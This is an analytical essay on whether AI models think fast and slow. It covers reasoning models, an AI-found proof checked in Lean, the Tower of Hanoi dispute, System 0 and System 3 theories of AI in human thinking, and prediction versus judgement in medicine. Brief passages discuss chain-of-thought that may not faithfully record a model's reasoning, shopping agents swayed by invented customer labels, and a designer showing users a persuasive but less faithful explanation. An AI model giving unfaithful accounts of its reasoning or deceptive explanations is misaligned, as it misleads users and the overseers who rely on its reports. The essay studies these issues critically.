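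The human times are less certain than the curve makes them look. Some came from existing data, some came from small trials, and another language model, Claude Opus 4.7, estimated the rest. But the trend looks similar when only measured times are used, and also when questions are measured by the fewest tokens the reasoning model o3-mini needs to solve them. On that measure, GPT-5.5 can solve questions that take o3-mini about 1,500 tokens without writing out any reasoning itself, and the doubling time is 437 days.

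I put less weight on the gap between the two growth rates, since one comes from software tasks and the other from a mix that includes some factual recall. The interval for the fast horizon also starts below 182 days, so the two rates could in principle be equal.

Three minutes is still a long time for an intuitive answer, and most people would need pencil and paper for such questions. A model's fast mode therefore already handles some of the questions that the simple rule reserves for human deliberation.

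### A proof on the third day

The best recent case of slow thinking by AI comes from mathematics. In early November 2026, the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem in quantum computing theory. The theorem implies that, on most random inputs, a quantum computer answering a yes-or-no question about a body of data can't use exponentially fewer reads of the data than an ordinary computer needs. *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (The Quantum Insider, November 2026) reports that the company's research system, which ran a non-public Anthropic model, found the proof on the third day of a run.

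There was no known proof for the model to recall, and a search that lasts days has to keep partial results and drop ideas that fail. We would readily call this deliberation if a person had done it. But we can't tell from one success how often such runs fail.

Unlike most decisions, a mathematical proof can also be checked mechanically. Lean, a program that checks every inference against fixed logical rules, has verified the proof, and human experts have since gone through it and understood it, as Scott Aaronson reports in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (November 2026). Because of Lean, people can trust the result without trusting the model's reasoning, but they still have to confirm that the statement Lean checked is the one they meant.

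### Do the written steps do the work?

Sceptics object that a model's written steps may not reflect the computation behind its answer. The steps may have no effect on the answer, or they may help produce it but be an unreliable record of how the model reached it.

On hard problems, the reasoning steps clearly help. Erasing them reduced the networks in *Ceiling of a Task* to guessing. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *No Global Plan in Chain-of-Thought*, looked for signs that two models had the answer before they began reasoning. They trained a small add-on network to predict the final answer from the model's internal numbers at each point in the chain. One task was to say whether a digit appears an odd or even number of times in a list. The add-on did no better than a coin toss until the model had counted the last digit, and then its accuracy jumped above 90 percent.

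On easier, common-sense questions, by contrast, the add-on could often detect a vague version of the answer near the start, though this version was less accurate than the model's eventual answer. A method based on these signals let one model skip its written reasoning in up to 16 percent of cases with little loss of accuracy, so some of that reasoning is unnecessary. A failed prediction is also weaker evidence than a successful one, because the answer might be present in a form the add-on can't read.

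The charge that a model's written reasoning is unreliable is harder to answer. *Ceiling of a Task* points out that its results don't require a chain to be faithful or readable, only that later steps build on earlier ones. R1-Zero's rewards depended on the answer and the format, so they didn't favour an honest account of its reasoning. A doctor who reads a model's reasoning to check a diagnosis may find a real mistake, but shouldn't treat the text as a full record of why the model gave that answer.

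The model can still count as deliberating under Evans and Stanovich's strict definition of Type 2 thinking, which doesn't require an accurate report of one's own reasons. The written text serves as working memory, and a model can reason from an assumption for a page and then abandon it.

### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Apple, is the best-known criticism of machine reasoning. It tested models on four puzzles of adjustable difficulty. In one, the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so three disks need 7 moves and eight need 255.

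On easy puzzles, models without written reasoning did as well as reasoning models or better. Reasoning models did better on harder puzzles, but as the difficulty rose further, the accuracy of both kinds fell to nearly zero, at around eight disks in the Tower of Hanoi. Two results looked especially bad: reasoning models wrote less as they neared that point, although they were well below their length limit, and they failed at about the same point even when the prompt contained the method for solving the puzzle.

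Lawsen replied to Apple's paper within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), most of which was written by the AI model Claude Opus. After the reply went viral, Lawsen said it was a joke full of errors, The Decoder reported. Marcus, in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, counted this in Apple's favour.

But one of Lawsen's objections was correct. In Apple's River Crossing puzzle, pairs of people cross a river under rules about who may be left with whom. The puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs if the boat holds only three people, and Apple's team had counted these cases as failures. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) reran the test with only solvable cases, and Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably got 100 pairs across in a boat for four.

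Lawsen's other main objection, that the models ran out of room to list their moves, is weaker. By his own figures, they had room to list the moves for 12 or 13 disks, but most failed before reaching nine. When Dellibarda Varela's team asked for only a few moves at a time, the model still failed at around eight disks.

A more convincing explanation is that the models knew what to do but slipped while doing it. If each step succeeds with probability p, the number of steps H that a model completes without error half the time is

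H = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

H, the number of steps at which the chance of an error-free run falls to 50 percent, is about 69 at 99 percent accuracy per step and about 693 at 99.9 percent. A small error rate per step can therefore produce what looks like a sudden collapse of reasoning.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested models by giving them both the plan and the facts, so that they only had to look up numbers in a list and keep a running total. Without written reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 failed to complete even four steps in one go. R1, the reasoning model built on it, completed more than 100, and GPT-5 completed more than 2,100. Models without reasoning also made more mistakes when the text contained their earlier mistakes, but reasoning models didn't. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) found that models' failures on the Tower of Hanoi were consistent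 with small random errors building up, even when the disk labels were shuffled to rule out memorised solutions.

If slips are the problem, checking each step should solve it. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, split a 20-disk puzzle into 1,048,575 single moves. For each move, their system asked a model repeatedly until one answer was k votes ahead of any other. If a single answer is right with probability p and there is only one rival answer, the right one wins with probability

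1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)ᵏ)

With p at 99 percent and k at 4, the vote goes wrong about once in 100 million moves, so the system has a 99 percent chance of solving the whole puzzle. It did finish without an error, using fairly small models that didn't reason at length. People had divided the task into steps beforehand, so this is better evidence of reliable execution than of deliberation. Still, it is striking that a million quick answers, suitably arranged, can complete such a long and exacting task.

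Newer models still fail when problems get hard enough. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 passed the fourth level of its Tower of Hanoi test, and that every model failed the top level of a puzzle about pouring water between jugs.

*Not an Illusion but a Manifestation* (2025) compares the drop in effort near the collapse to people giving up. People's pupils widen as they hold more digits in memory, then narrow when there are too many to hold. The two curves look alike, but very different causes can produce similar curves, and the paper presents the comparison as a hypothesis for others to test.

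### More reasoning, different mistakes

Whether thinking longer makes a model harder to manipulate depends on the kind of manipulation. The shopping test of decision models followed an experiment by Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026), reported in *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*. They had six language models make 21,600 choices between pairs of groceries, half with reasoning switched off and half with it set to high.

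With reasoning, the models kept 86 percent of preselected products, down from 92 percent without it, and followed a label about other customers 98 percent of the time, up from 96 percent. The effects varied widely between models. Reasoning cut Gemini 3.5 Flash's acceptance of preselected products from 84 to 48 percent, about the rate expected by chance. It raised the smaller GPT-5.4-mini's compliance with the customer label from 91 to 99 percent.

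If two products are otherwise similar, it is sensible to follow the label and let other customers' opinions decide. But a seller can invent those opinions, and a model that reasons carefully from a false label can still buy the wrong product.

Longer reasoning may also make models less accurate at working out what other people believe. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested models on stories with questions such as what one character thinks another believes. On the hardest set, OpenAI's o3 scored 0.838 at its lowest reasoning effort and 0.693 at its highest. DeepSeek-R1's mistakes were mostly in its longest responses.

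Some of R1's mistakes may be answers cut off by a length limit. Where they could, the experimenters capped responses at 2,048 tokens, or roughly 8,000 to 9,000 characters of English, and R1's mistakes cluster between 8,000 and 10,000 characters. One of the paper's fixes, stopping the reasoning early and forcing an answer, would also help if the cap were the problem. The cap doesn't explain as easily why R1 did much better when the experimenters removed the multiple-choice options. R1's written reasoning suggested that it had been comparing the options with the story instead of working out an answer.

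### Passing steps between a fast model and a slow one

Many engineers now combine the two modes. *Thinking Fast, Anywhere* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes AnyS1, a system for agents, which are models that carry out tasks in many steps. Given a written procedure, it runs the fixed steps as ordinary code, uses a large model for open-ended writing, and uses a small decision model for choices from set lists. Such choices make up 64.5 percent of the steps in the procedures the researchers collected.

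If the small model's probability for its top option is above a threshold, the system takes that option. Otherwise, it sends the case to the large model. The same rule could send the case to a person instead. In tests involving customer service, household tasks and online shopping, the system cut costs by 75 to 91 percent without lowering the success rate. The comparison was with a large model that handled every step, so some of the saving came from the ordinary code.

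This approach depends on the small model being well calibrated, because when it is confidently wrong, the case never reaches the large model. To tune the threshold for a particular task, the researchers look for at least 95 percent agreement between the two models. This keeps the small model's answers close to the large model's, but it can't catch mistakes that both models make.

It is safer to check the fast answer itself when a program can do so. *Dual Process Motion Planning* (Yan, Fabiano and Abate, 2026) describes a robot navigation system in which a fast network proposes a route and a program tests whether it reaches the goal without hitting anything. A slower solver takes over only if the route fails. The solver's successful routes then become training examples for the fast network, much as practice makes a human skill automatic. The program can test a route because it has a map of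 the obstacles, but no equivalent test exists for a diagnosis before treatment starts.

### Does the slow thinking still belong to people?

As a claim about ability, the rule fails in mathematics, in much of programming, and in other work where a program can check the answers. Reinforcement learning needs that feedback, so Kahneman and Klein's condition for trusting intuition, practice with clear feedback, also applies to a model's slow thinking. A model can write ten pages on whether a rival government will back down, but questions like that don't meet the condition. Neither do many medical decisions in which the outcome takes years to appear and nobody learns what a different treatment would have done. A model's success in mathematics is little reason to prefer its deliberation to a person's in these cases, though the person's isn't necessarily better.

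Deliberation also includes deciding how bad one error is compared with another, and longer calculation doesn't settle that.

The rule has a practical problem too. If a model works on a case for hours and a person then has ten minutes to approve the result, the model has done the slow thinking and the person is relying on intuition. A real human check would need much more time, or a way to break the result into parts that a person or a program can test separately. Lean does this for proofs, but doctors, judges and military commanders have nothing comparable.

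## The view that AI is a new layer in human thinking

Even people with plenty of time to check an AI's answer usually work from what the software shows them. Some recent theories therefore classify AI by its role in a person's thinking rather than by how it computes. One proposal, called System 0, is that AI filters and shapes information before a person's own thinking begins. Another, called System 3, is that AI is a form of reasoning outside the brain. Supporters of the two proposals disagree about whether AI can become part of someone's mind, a question philosophers were debating long before chatbots existed.

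### Otto's notebook

*The Extended Mind* (1998), by the philosophers Clark and Chalmers, is the best-known argument that a tool can be part of a mind. Their main example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and keeps a notebook of everything he needs to remember. He wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York, so he looks up the address in his notebook and walks to 53rd Street. Inga wants to go too, and she remembers the address. Most people would say that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she thought about it. Clark and Chalmers say that Otto also believed it before he looked it up, because the notebook does for him what memory does for her.

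Their general rule, now known as the parity principle, is that a process that would count as thinking if it happened in the head also counts as thinking when it happens outside the head. For example, players of the computer game Tetris have to fit falling shapes into gaps. Turning a shape on the screen takes about 300 milliseconds, including the time to choose the button, while turning it in the imagination takes about 1,000. So players often turn the shape on the screen to find out whether it will fit.

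The rule needs limits, or every library book would be part of every reader's mind. Clark and Chalmers list four features of Otto's case. He rarely acts without consulting the notebook when it is relevant, he can get at it easily, he automatically accepts what he reads there, and he wrote it down because he had already accepted it. They thought the Internet would lack several of these features for most people, which was surely right in 1998. A chatbot on a phone now offers easy access, and some users probably also consult it constantly and accept its answers automatically. But it lacks the fourth feature, because its users have never seen most of what it will tell them. Clark and Chalmers weren't sure that the fourth feature was necessary, and whether AI can extend a mind depends heavily on whether it is.

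Heersmink (2014), in *Dimensions of integration in embedded and extended cognitive systems*, replaces the yes-or-no test with eight matters of degree. He also drops the requirement that a tool should work like part of a brain, since people mostly use tools for things that brains do badly. Here is how his dimensions might apply to Otto's notebook and to a navigation app:

| Dimension | What it measures | Otto's notebook | A navigation app |
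|---|---|---|---|
| Information flow | How information passes between person and tool | Otto writes, and later reads | The driver's position changes the next instruction |
| Reliability | Whether it is there when needed | He carries it everywhere | Usually, if the battery lasts |
| Durability | How long and how often the person uses it | Constantly | Often, for years |
| Trust | Whether the person takes the information as true | Yes, he wrote it | Usually, without checking |
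| Procedural transparency | Whether using it takes conscious attention | Very little | Little, after practice |
| Informational transparency | How easily the person understands the information | Easily | The route is clear, the reasons for it less so |
| Individualization | How closely it fits this person | Closely, and Otto did the fitting | Fairly closely, and the company's software did the fitting |
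| Transformation | How far using it changes the person or the tool | His routines depend on it | Drivers may lose practice at finding their own way |

The app scores quite high, but Heersmink sets no score at which a tool becomes part of a mind. He offers the dimensions as a toolbox for comparing cases and says they aren't necessary and sufficient conditions. The dimensions also leave out whose purposes the tool serves, which nobody needed to ask about the notebook.

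### What happens before a person starts to choose

Giuseppe Riva, a psychologist in Milan, was looking for a place to have dinner in Los Angeles with a colleague when Google Maps showed them quite different restaurants, because the app had tailored each map to its user's past behaviour. According to Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, this made Riva wonder how AI was changing the way people decide. *The case for human–AI interaction as system 0 thinking* (Chiriatti, Ganapini and colleagues, 2024), which Riva co-wrote, calls this AI layer in human thinking System 0. The zero indicates that the layer lies beneath Systems 1 and 2 and prepares the material for both. Riva could choose by gut feeling (System 1) or compare every menu (System 2), but either way he would be choosing from the restaurants on his screen.

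Bergamaschi Ganapini, Chiriatti and colleagues (2026), in *Before You Think*, describe a fuller version of System 0 with three levels. At the computational level, software learns from a person's behaviour and arranges information for them in advance. At the psychological level, the person relies on the software out of habit and experiences its output as their own thinking. At the epistemic level, which concerns knowledge, the software determines what deserves attention. A complete System 0 operates at all three levels, and they accept that a lot of current AI doesn't. They exclude newspapers, which also select information, because a newspaper doesn't adjust itself to each reader and its influence is easier to see. Others define System 0 differently. *Toward a New Science of AI as Cognitive Infrastructure* (2025), for instance, includes media and technology in general, which leaves little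 difference between System 0 and the extended mind.

One of their examples is Google's AI Overviews, the written summaries that appear with search results. Suppose someone asks whether a painkiller is safe to take with a blood pressure drug. With a plain list of links, they would have to judge which sites looked reliable, open a few, and perhaps notice that two disagreed. A summary does that work for them. However carefully they think about the summary, they won't know about a disagreement it left out.

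The summary comes after the person has started to think, since they had to think of the question, but before they weigh the evidence. The restaurant map fits the theory better, since Riva hadn't asked the app to leave anything out. So do the marks on a mammogram that steer a radiologist's eye.

A navigation app trades off speed, tolls and quiet streets before it shows the driver a route. Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues argue that regular users stop treating the route as a recommendation and see it as simply the way to get there. They also cite a 2020 study by Dahmani and Bohbot, in which habitual users of satellite navigation were worse at finding their way without it. A more speculative example is a smartwatch with alerts for tiredness. People who come to rely on these alerts may stop asking themselves how they feel.

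### When the tool serves someone else

Otto uses his notebook for his own goals. Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues worry about tools that become part of how a person thinks but serve somebody else's goals, which they call cognitive colonization. They give four conditions for it, which a hypothetical navigation app can illustrate. The app's maker secretly takes money to send drivers past certain petrol stations.

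The first condition is outside direction, meaning the maker rather than the driver decides the app's aim. The second is incorporation, meaning the driver treats the route as their own judgment and may keep using it when the app is off. The third is opacity, because the driver can't see that payments affected the route. The last is misalignment, because the driver would reject the app's aim after thinking it over. A pocket calculator doesn't meet these conditions, since its user decides what to calculate and it has no aim of its own.

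Misalignment makes colonization bad, and it's also the hardest condition to establish. Some drivers would be furious about the payments, while others might not mind because the app is free. Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues describe colonization as a theoretical construct that researchers haven't yet cleanly isolated, so it would be premature to say that ordinary navigation apps colonize anyone.

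It also seems odd to call AI a foreign power if it is part of a person's mind. They answer that AI can be fully integrated without being native, much as a naturalised citizen is a full citizen. System 1 also produces biases that people reject on reflection, but it is native because it grew with the person and runs in the brain.

This isn't very convincing, because Otto's notebook was meant to show that the skull is not an important boundary, and the word "native" brings that boundary back. A prejudice that someone learned from propaganda is stored in their brain, yet it may serve the propagandist as well as any app could. The petrol station app is objectionable because its maker chose the goal and hid it, which would be just as wrong if the app were only a tool. So people can take the warning about hidden goals seriously without first settling where the mind ends.

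### System 3, and the routes through it

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) treat AI as separate from the person and define System 3 by four properties. It is external, because it runs on computers and not in a nervous system. It is automated, because algorithms carry out the reasoning. It is data-driven, so its output reflects the gaps and biases of its training data. It is dynamic, meaning it responds to people and circumstances as they change, unlike a printed encyclopedia.

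Their central distinction is between offloading and surrender. Offloading means handing over part of a task, such as a long multiplication, while staying in charge of the problem. In surrender, a person adopts the AI's answer as their own with minimal scrutiny.

Someone solving the bat-and-ball puzzle can use intuition, deliberation or a chatbot. If they check the chatbot's reply against the puzzle, they are offloading. If they only glance at the puzzle and write down the reply, they have surrendered. Shaw and Nave also describe "autopilot", in which the person passes on the AI's answer without thinking about the question. AI can therefore replace intuition or deliberation, but some routes mix it with the person's own thinking. A surprising reply may prompt someone to think again, and after many replies their first hunches may change.

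Shaw and Nave don't consider surrender irrational in itself, since following a more accurate adviser is often sensible. In their experiments, people who consulted a chatbot usually followed it even when it was wrong. They counted these cases as surrender, but the records would look the same whether someone accepted the answer without checking or read the chatbot's explanation carefully and was wrongly persuaded.

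A third theory, Branda's "Thinkframes", is about groups. Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues describe Thinkframes as shared environments, such as social media feeds, in which AI guides what many people notice and how they interpret it. The main risk is that everyone starts to think alike. In a 2024 study by Doshi and Hauser, for example, people who used AI for creative work produced results that were more polished but also more alike. Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues object that people mostly share an environment, whereas AI increasingly adapts to each user. But personal feeds can still push millions of people the same way if one company's model produces them all, so the two descriptions seem compatible.

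### Is surrender just deference?

Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues don't think Shaw and Nave have found anything new. People have always accepted a confident doctor's diagnosis without following the reasoning, and philosophers already call this epistemic deference. The critics expect that a confident human adviser who gave the same wrong answers would produce much the same results. They argue that if AI is only faster and easier to reach than a human adviser, the difference is one of degree and doesn't justify proposing a new cognitive system.

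In Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), Shaw contrasts AI with human experts. A human expert knows one field, isn't always available, and shows signs of doubt that encourage people to question the advice, while AI covers almost every field at any hour and shows little doubt. Nave adds that people who surrender to AI adopt its decision without recognising that they have handed the decision over. A patient, by contrast, normally knows that the diagnosis came from the doctor.

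The best defence of System 3 uses evidence that its critics cite. Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues point to experiments by Glickman and Sharot in which interacting with AI amplified people's biases more than interacting with other people did. They take this to suggest a mechanism other than deference. If they are right, a human adviser would not have the same effect as an AI, which contradicts their prediction that the two would have the same effect in Shaw and Nave's experiments. They also can't easily dismiss the difference as one of degree, because System 0 relies on Heersmink's dimensions, which are all matters of degree.

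Still, Shaw's points support the idea of surrender better than the idea of a third system. They describe conditions in which people defer to AI more often and less cautiously. That deserves a name and could matter a great deal in a hospital, but it doesn't require revising the theory of the mind.

The critics also argue that if people surrender to AI, it can't be one of the mind's systems, because nobody can surrender to a part of their own mind. This objection applies mostly to the name "System 3", since Shaw and Nave place System 3 outside the brain and write that it is "not internalized, but it is internalized in consequence". People also do give in to parts of their own minds, as when they answer "10 cents" to the bat-and-ball problem without checking.

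A better criticism is that System 3 mainly covers people who ask for help, while AI increasingly acts before anyone asks. Shaw and Nave's model does allow AI to process something before the person has thought about it. But their experiments used a chatbot that responded only when asked, so we can learn little from them about filters and feeds.

### Integration or habit?

Supporters of System 0 need evidence that AI has become part of people's thinking, but most of the evidence they offer would also fit ordinary habit. People who stop finding their own way get worse at it, just as people who stop speaking a language do. A passenger who always takes taxis may be lost without a taxi driver, but the taxi driver isn't part of the passenger's mind. Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues admit that dependence alone is compatible with ordinary tool use. Their more important claim is that drivers given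 a route experience it as their own judgment, but they cite no study to support this.

Their evidence on writing is mixed. In work by Hohenstein and colleagues, people who used AI suggestions in their emails had trouble telling the suggested wording from their own. This is probably the best evidence for integration, although people who write with a human co-author may have the same trouble. The "AI Ghostwriter Effect", which they also cite, is evidence against integration. People in that study didn't feel the AI's text was theirs, but declared themselves its authors anyway. That looks more like taking credit for someone else's work than mistaking it for one's own.

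They also rely on the finding that people can keep an AI's bias after the AI is gone. But if a tool is part of someone's mind, their thinking should lose something when the tool is removed, as Otto's would if he lost his notebook. A bias that remains must be in the person's own memory or habits. The person has learned it, just as students can learn a wrong rule from a teacher and keep it after the lesson.

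The psychologist Julian Jara-Ettinger suggested a similar test to Communications of the ACM. Without System 2, he said, people would have a fundamentally different kind of mind, and without anything to write on they couldn't have invented rockets. He doubted that people who don't use ChatGPT are so different from those who do. *AI as Part of Self* (2026) finds System 0 useful but describes it as a theoretical proposal that has not yet been directly validated with evidence. For now, habit and learning explain most of the evidence more simply.

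### Replacing the AI with a person

Researchers could test whether surrender to AI differs from deference by repeating Shaw and Nave's puzzles with human advisers who give the same answers as the AI, in the same words, at the same speed and with the same confidence. If people follow both equally often, deference is enough to explain the results. If they follow the AI more, check it less and are more likely to remember its answers as their own, surrender to AI is something more specific than deference.

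*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) compared participants who decided on a donation after talking to a chatbot, talking to another person, or receiving no advice. Participants rated the chatbot as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human adviser, but donations didn't differ between the groups. Trusting an adviser more therefore doesn't necessarily mean following its advice more. The study doesn't settle the dispute, though, because the two kinds of adviser behaved differently (for example, the chatbots shared more facts) and a donation decision has no right answer.

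Labels matter as well. *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (2026) found that people rated the same AI-written advice about half a standard deviation higher when it was labelled as an expert's than when it had no label. So the experimenters would need to vary who gives the advice separately from who participants think is giving it. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) describes a forecasting game that does part of this, in which players make a forecast, see advice presented as coming from an AI or a human expert, and then revise their forecast. Recording the first forecast lets researchers measure how far the advice moved players, but it also makes players think before the AI gets involved, so the game can't test System 0.

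Shaw argues that AI differs from human advisers because it is always available and answers questions on everything. An experiment that makes the human adviser equally available removes that difference. Equal results would therefore show that a single piece of AI advice influences people no more than an expert's, but not that people defer to AI and to experts equally in daily life.

To test System 0, researchers could instead give everyone the same shortlist, and vary whether an AI or a person compiled it and whether people saw it before or after forming their own view. They could then reveal that the list favoured a sponsor. People who had only relied on the list should be able to discount it, while those who had absorbed it into their thinking would find this harder because they couldn't tell which of their preferences came from it. *Gradual Cognitive Externalization* (2026), which proposes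 a rival theory, at least states that the theory would fail if long-term studies didn't find people and their AI systems converging as it predicts.

### Who chose the options?

The practical lesson of System 0 survives even if AI never becomes part of anyone's mind. Suppose software gives a doctor a shortlist of treatments. Then

P(doctor picks the best) = P(best is on the list) × P(doctor picks it, if it is on the list)

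If the shortlist includes the best treatment 80 percent of the time and the doctor then picks it 90 percent of the time, the patient gets the best treatment 72 percent of the time. A better doctor, or one with more time to deliberate, can't get above 80 percent without looking beyond the shortlist. The shortlist still helps patients if the doctor would find the best treatment only 60 percent of the time without it. But a rule that "the doctor decides" covers only the doctor's choice from the shortlist, not which treatments are on it.

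Human assistants have always drawn up shortlists too, so making the final choice never guaranteed full control. The differences are that a doctor can ask a human assistant what they left out, and that one piece of software can leave out the same treatment in hundreds of hospitals.

Each theory implies a different remedy. If the danger is surrender, the decision-maker needs reasons to check the AI's answers, such as feedback on past decisions and a clear signal when the AI is unsure. If the danger is uniform thinking, hospitals might deliberately use different systems. If the danger is filtering, checking the final answer comes too late, so someone has to examine the filter. Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues say vigilance and a better information environment won't be enough alone, but they don't propose a specific alternative.

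Two fairly simple measures would help. Doctors could write down their own options before they see the software's list, which would also keep them in some practice at coming up with options. The software could also regularly show them a random sample of what it had excluded. For example, a clinic using the MASAI trial's arrangement could send some of the scans scored 1 to 9 to a second radiologist anyway, to find out what a single reader misses. Because cancer is rare in that group, the sample would need to include thousands of scans, and reading them would take up some of the time the software saved.

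## The view that AI predicts and people decide what matters

The labels System 0, 1, 2 and 3 all describe AI in terms used for the mind. Some researchers think these terms cause more confusion than they clear up. An alternative from economics divides each decision into two parts, regardless of how machines think. AI makes predictions, and people judge how good or bad each outcome would be.

### Acting on an analogy

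*Machine Thinking, Fast and Slow* (Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2020) says that machines don't think fast and slow in the sense that people do. The paper studies the comparison anyway, because people who believe it build and use machines differently.

Engineers mostly agree that machine learning is the fast kind of thinking, but users seem to have assumed that machines think slowly, by explicit rules. Users trust a machine more to solve a numerical problem than to pick out a good joke or a good employee. Bonnefon and Rahwan interpret this as trusting machines to think slowly but not fast. When people hear that machines can also work by something like intuition, they become more willing to trust them with subjective tasks, even though the machines have not improved at those tasks.

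Response time affects trust too. In research by Efendić and colleagues, people trusted a person's prediction more if it had taken a long time, and a machine's prediction less. (Reasoning models may have changed this since, because their users are used to waiting.)

Designers can exploit such reactions. A machine that gives reasons can be more convincing because it looks like a slow thinker, but the reasons usually only approximate its computation. Bonnefon and Rahwan imagine a designer choosing between two explanations, one slightly more faithful to the computation and the other far more convincing because it fits a common bias. Showing the more convincing one would deceive users who expected the most faithful explanation.

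Dahlgren Lindström, Mackay and Dignum (2022) complain in *Thinking Fast And Slow In Human-Centered AI* that AI research often uses Kahneman's idea of fast and slow thinking as a "token reference" without meeting psychologists' definitions. For example, researchers treat "fast" as another word for "neural". Dahlgren Lindström et al. also reject the view that people are flawed and AI can fix them, because human bias depends heavily on the situation.

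Writers still use "System 1" and "System 2" loosely. In one passage, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) first uses System 1 for language models that answer at once and System 2 for step-by-step methods. It then uses System 1 for the tradition behind all language models and System 2 for the tools they use. A model that writes out a long proof without tools is therefore System 2 under the first definition and System 1 under the second.

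This criticism does not apply to more careful uses. For example, Evans and Stanovich define Type 2 thinking precisely enough to compare it with what a reasoning model does.

### Libraries and markets

*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) compares large models with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which let people use information that others have gathered. In the paper's example, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a cover letter is drawing on thousands of earlier applicants and on the workers who rated the model's answers during training.

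These technologies are useful because they simplify. A price condenses a great deal about supply and demand into one number, so a buyer needn't know how anyone makes the product. But leaving things out can also do harm. Farrell and colleagues say that central banks reduced the financial economy to a few key variables and paid little attention to housing, where the instability behind the 2008 crisis was building. They expect large models to be most accurate in situations that are common in their training data and least accurate in rare or new ones, so a doctor with an unusual patient has reason to be cautious about a model's answers.

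Their claim that large models aren't agents has held up less well. In March 2025 they wrote that AI systems were very far from matching the human ability to build new models of the world and revise them in light of evidence. *AI as Social Technology*, a later paper that builds on theirs, still calls it a category error to see large models as self-motivated agents in the making. But the system that proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture worked for days on a problem nobody had solved, which is hard to describe as looking something up. A model can be both a cultural technology and an agent, since agents such as doctors also rely on knowledge that others have gathered.

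### What a prediction leaves undecided

In *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity* (2019), the economists Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb define prediction as using known information to generate new information, which includes recognising a face as well as forecasting the weather. They define judgement as working out how good or bad each action would be in each situation. They take no position on whether AI mimics human intelligence.

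One of their examples is a bank that has to approve or refuse a card payment. If it knew whether the payment was honest, the choice would be obvious. If it is unsure, it also needs to know how bad it is to turn away an honest customer and how bad it is to pay a thief. It should then choose the action x with the highest expected value:

value of x = sum over all situations s of P(s) × u(x, s)

Here P(s) is the probability of situation s, and u(x, s) is how good action x would be in that situation. AI supplies P, and people supply u.

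An example shows how predicting and deciding what matters depend on each other. Suppose a patient has one of two equally common kinds of tumour, and can have an operation or wait. She rates waiting at 6 out of 10 in either case. The operation would be worth 10 or 0 to her, depending on how she feels about the recovery and side effects. Until she has thought about those, she considers 10 and 0 equally likely for each kind of tumour. The operation is worth 5 on average, so she waits. A test that identifies the tumour wouldn't help, because the operation would still be worth 5 on average whatever the result.

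Now suppose she thinks it over and concludes that the operation is worth 10 for the first kind of tumour and 0 for the second. Without the test she still waits, which is worth 6. With the test, she can have the operation if she has the first kind and wait if she has the second, for an average value of 8. In general, Agrawal and colleagues find that prediction and judgement make each other more valuable as long as judgement isn't too difficult.

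### From a probability to a biopsy

The recall threshold for mammograms, 1 / (M + 1), combines a prediction and a judgement in this way. For any choice about whether to act, let C be the cost of acting needlessly and B the net benefit of acting when action is needed, after subtracting the cost of the action itself. M is then B / C. Acting is better on average when p × B is greater than (1 − p) × C, which means that the probability p that action is needed has to be above

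p* = C / (B + C)

Suppose a model gives a woman a 10 percent chance of cancer, and she has to decide whether to have a biopsy, in which a doctor removes a small piece of tissue for testing. If the benefit of a biopsy when she has cancer is 20 times the harm of one when she doesn't, a biopsy is worthwhile above a 1/21 chance of cancer, or about 4.8 percent, and she should have it. If the benefit is only 5 times the harm, the threshold is 1/6, or about 16.7 percent, and she shouldn't. Even if the model is perfectly calibrated, two women with the same scan can reasonably choose differently because one dreads a missed cancer more or minds the procedure less.

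A doctor can also rearrange the formula to show that, at probability p, acting makes sense if B / C is greater than (1 − p) / p, which is 9 when p is 10 percent. Of ten women with that score, one has cancer and nine would have a needless biopsy. The doctor can ask the patient whether finding the one cancer is worth the nine needless biopsies, which she can answer without understanding neural networks.

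Better predictions make such disagreements rarer. If a more informative scan moved the woman's chance of cancer to 1 percent, neither threshold would call for a biopsy, and if it moved her chance to 60 percent, both would. So weighing the outcomes precisely matters most when the prediction is uncertain. If a model's predictions were nearly always close to certain, people would rarely need to do this, at least in cases like the card payment, where everyone agrees what to do once they know the facts.

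Leaving judgment to people doesn't guarantee anyone's job. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2016 that it was no longer worth training radiologists. Agrawal and colleagues point out that a radiologist's report is largely a prediction for another doctor to use. They leave open whether radiologists are the best people to weigh the outcomes, work that may move to the treating doctor or a new kind of specialist.

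### Values inside the prediction

In practice the two roles overlap, because someone has to choose what the model will predict. Developers could train mammogram software to predict whether a woman has any cancer, or only whether she has one that would shorten her life. Some tumours grow so slowly that they would never harm her. Finding one of those does her little good, so B is lower on average when the software predicts any cancer. A clinic that used this software, but set its threshold with dangerous cancers in mind, would send too many women for biopsies. Bail decisions involve the same kind of choice. *Man and machine* (2026) notes that a risk tool can predict rearrest, failure to appear in court or a new conviction.

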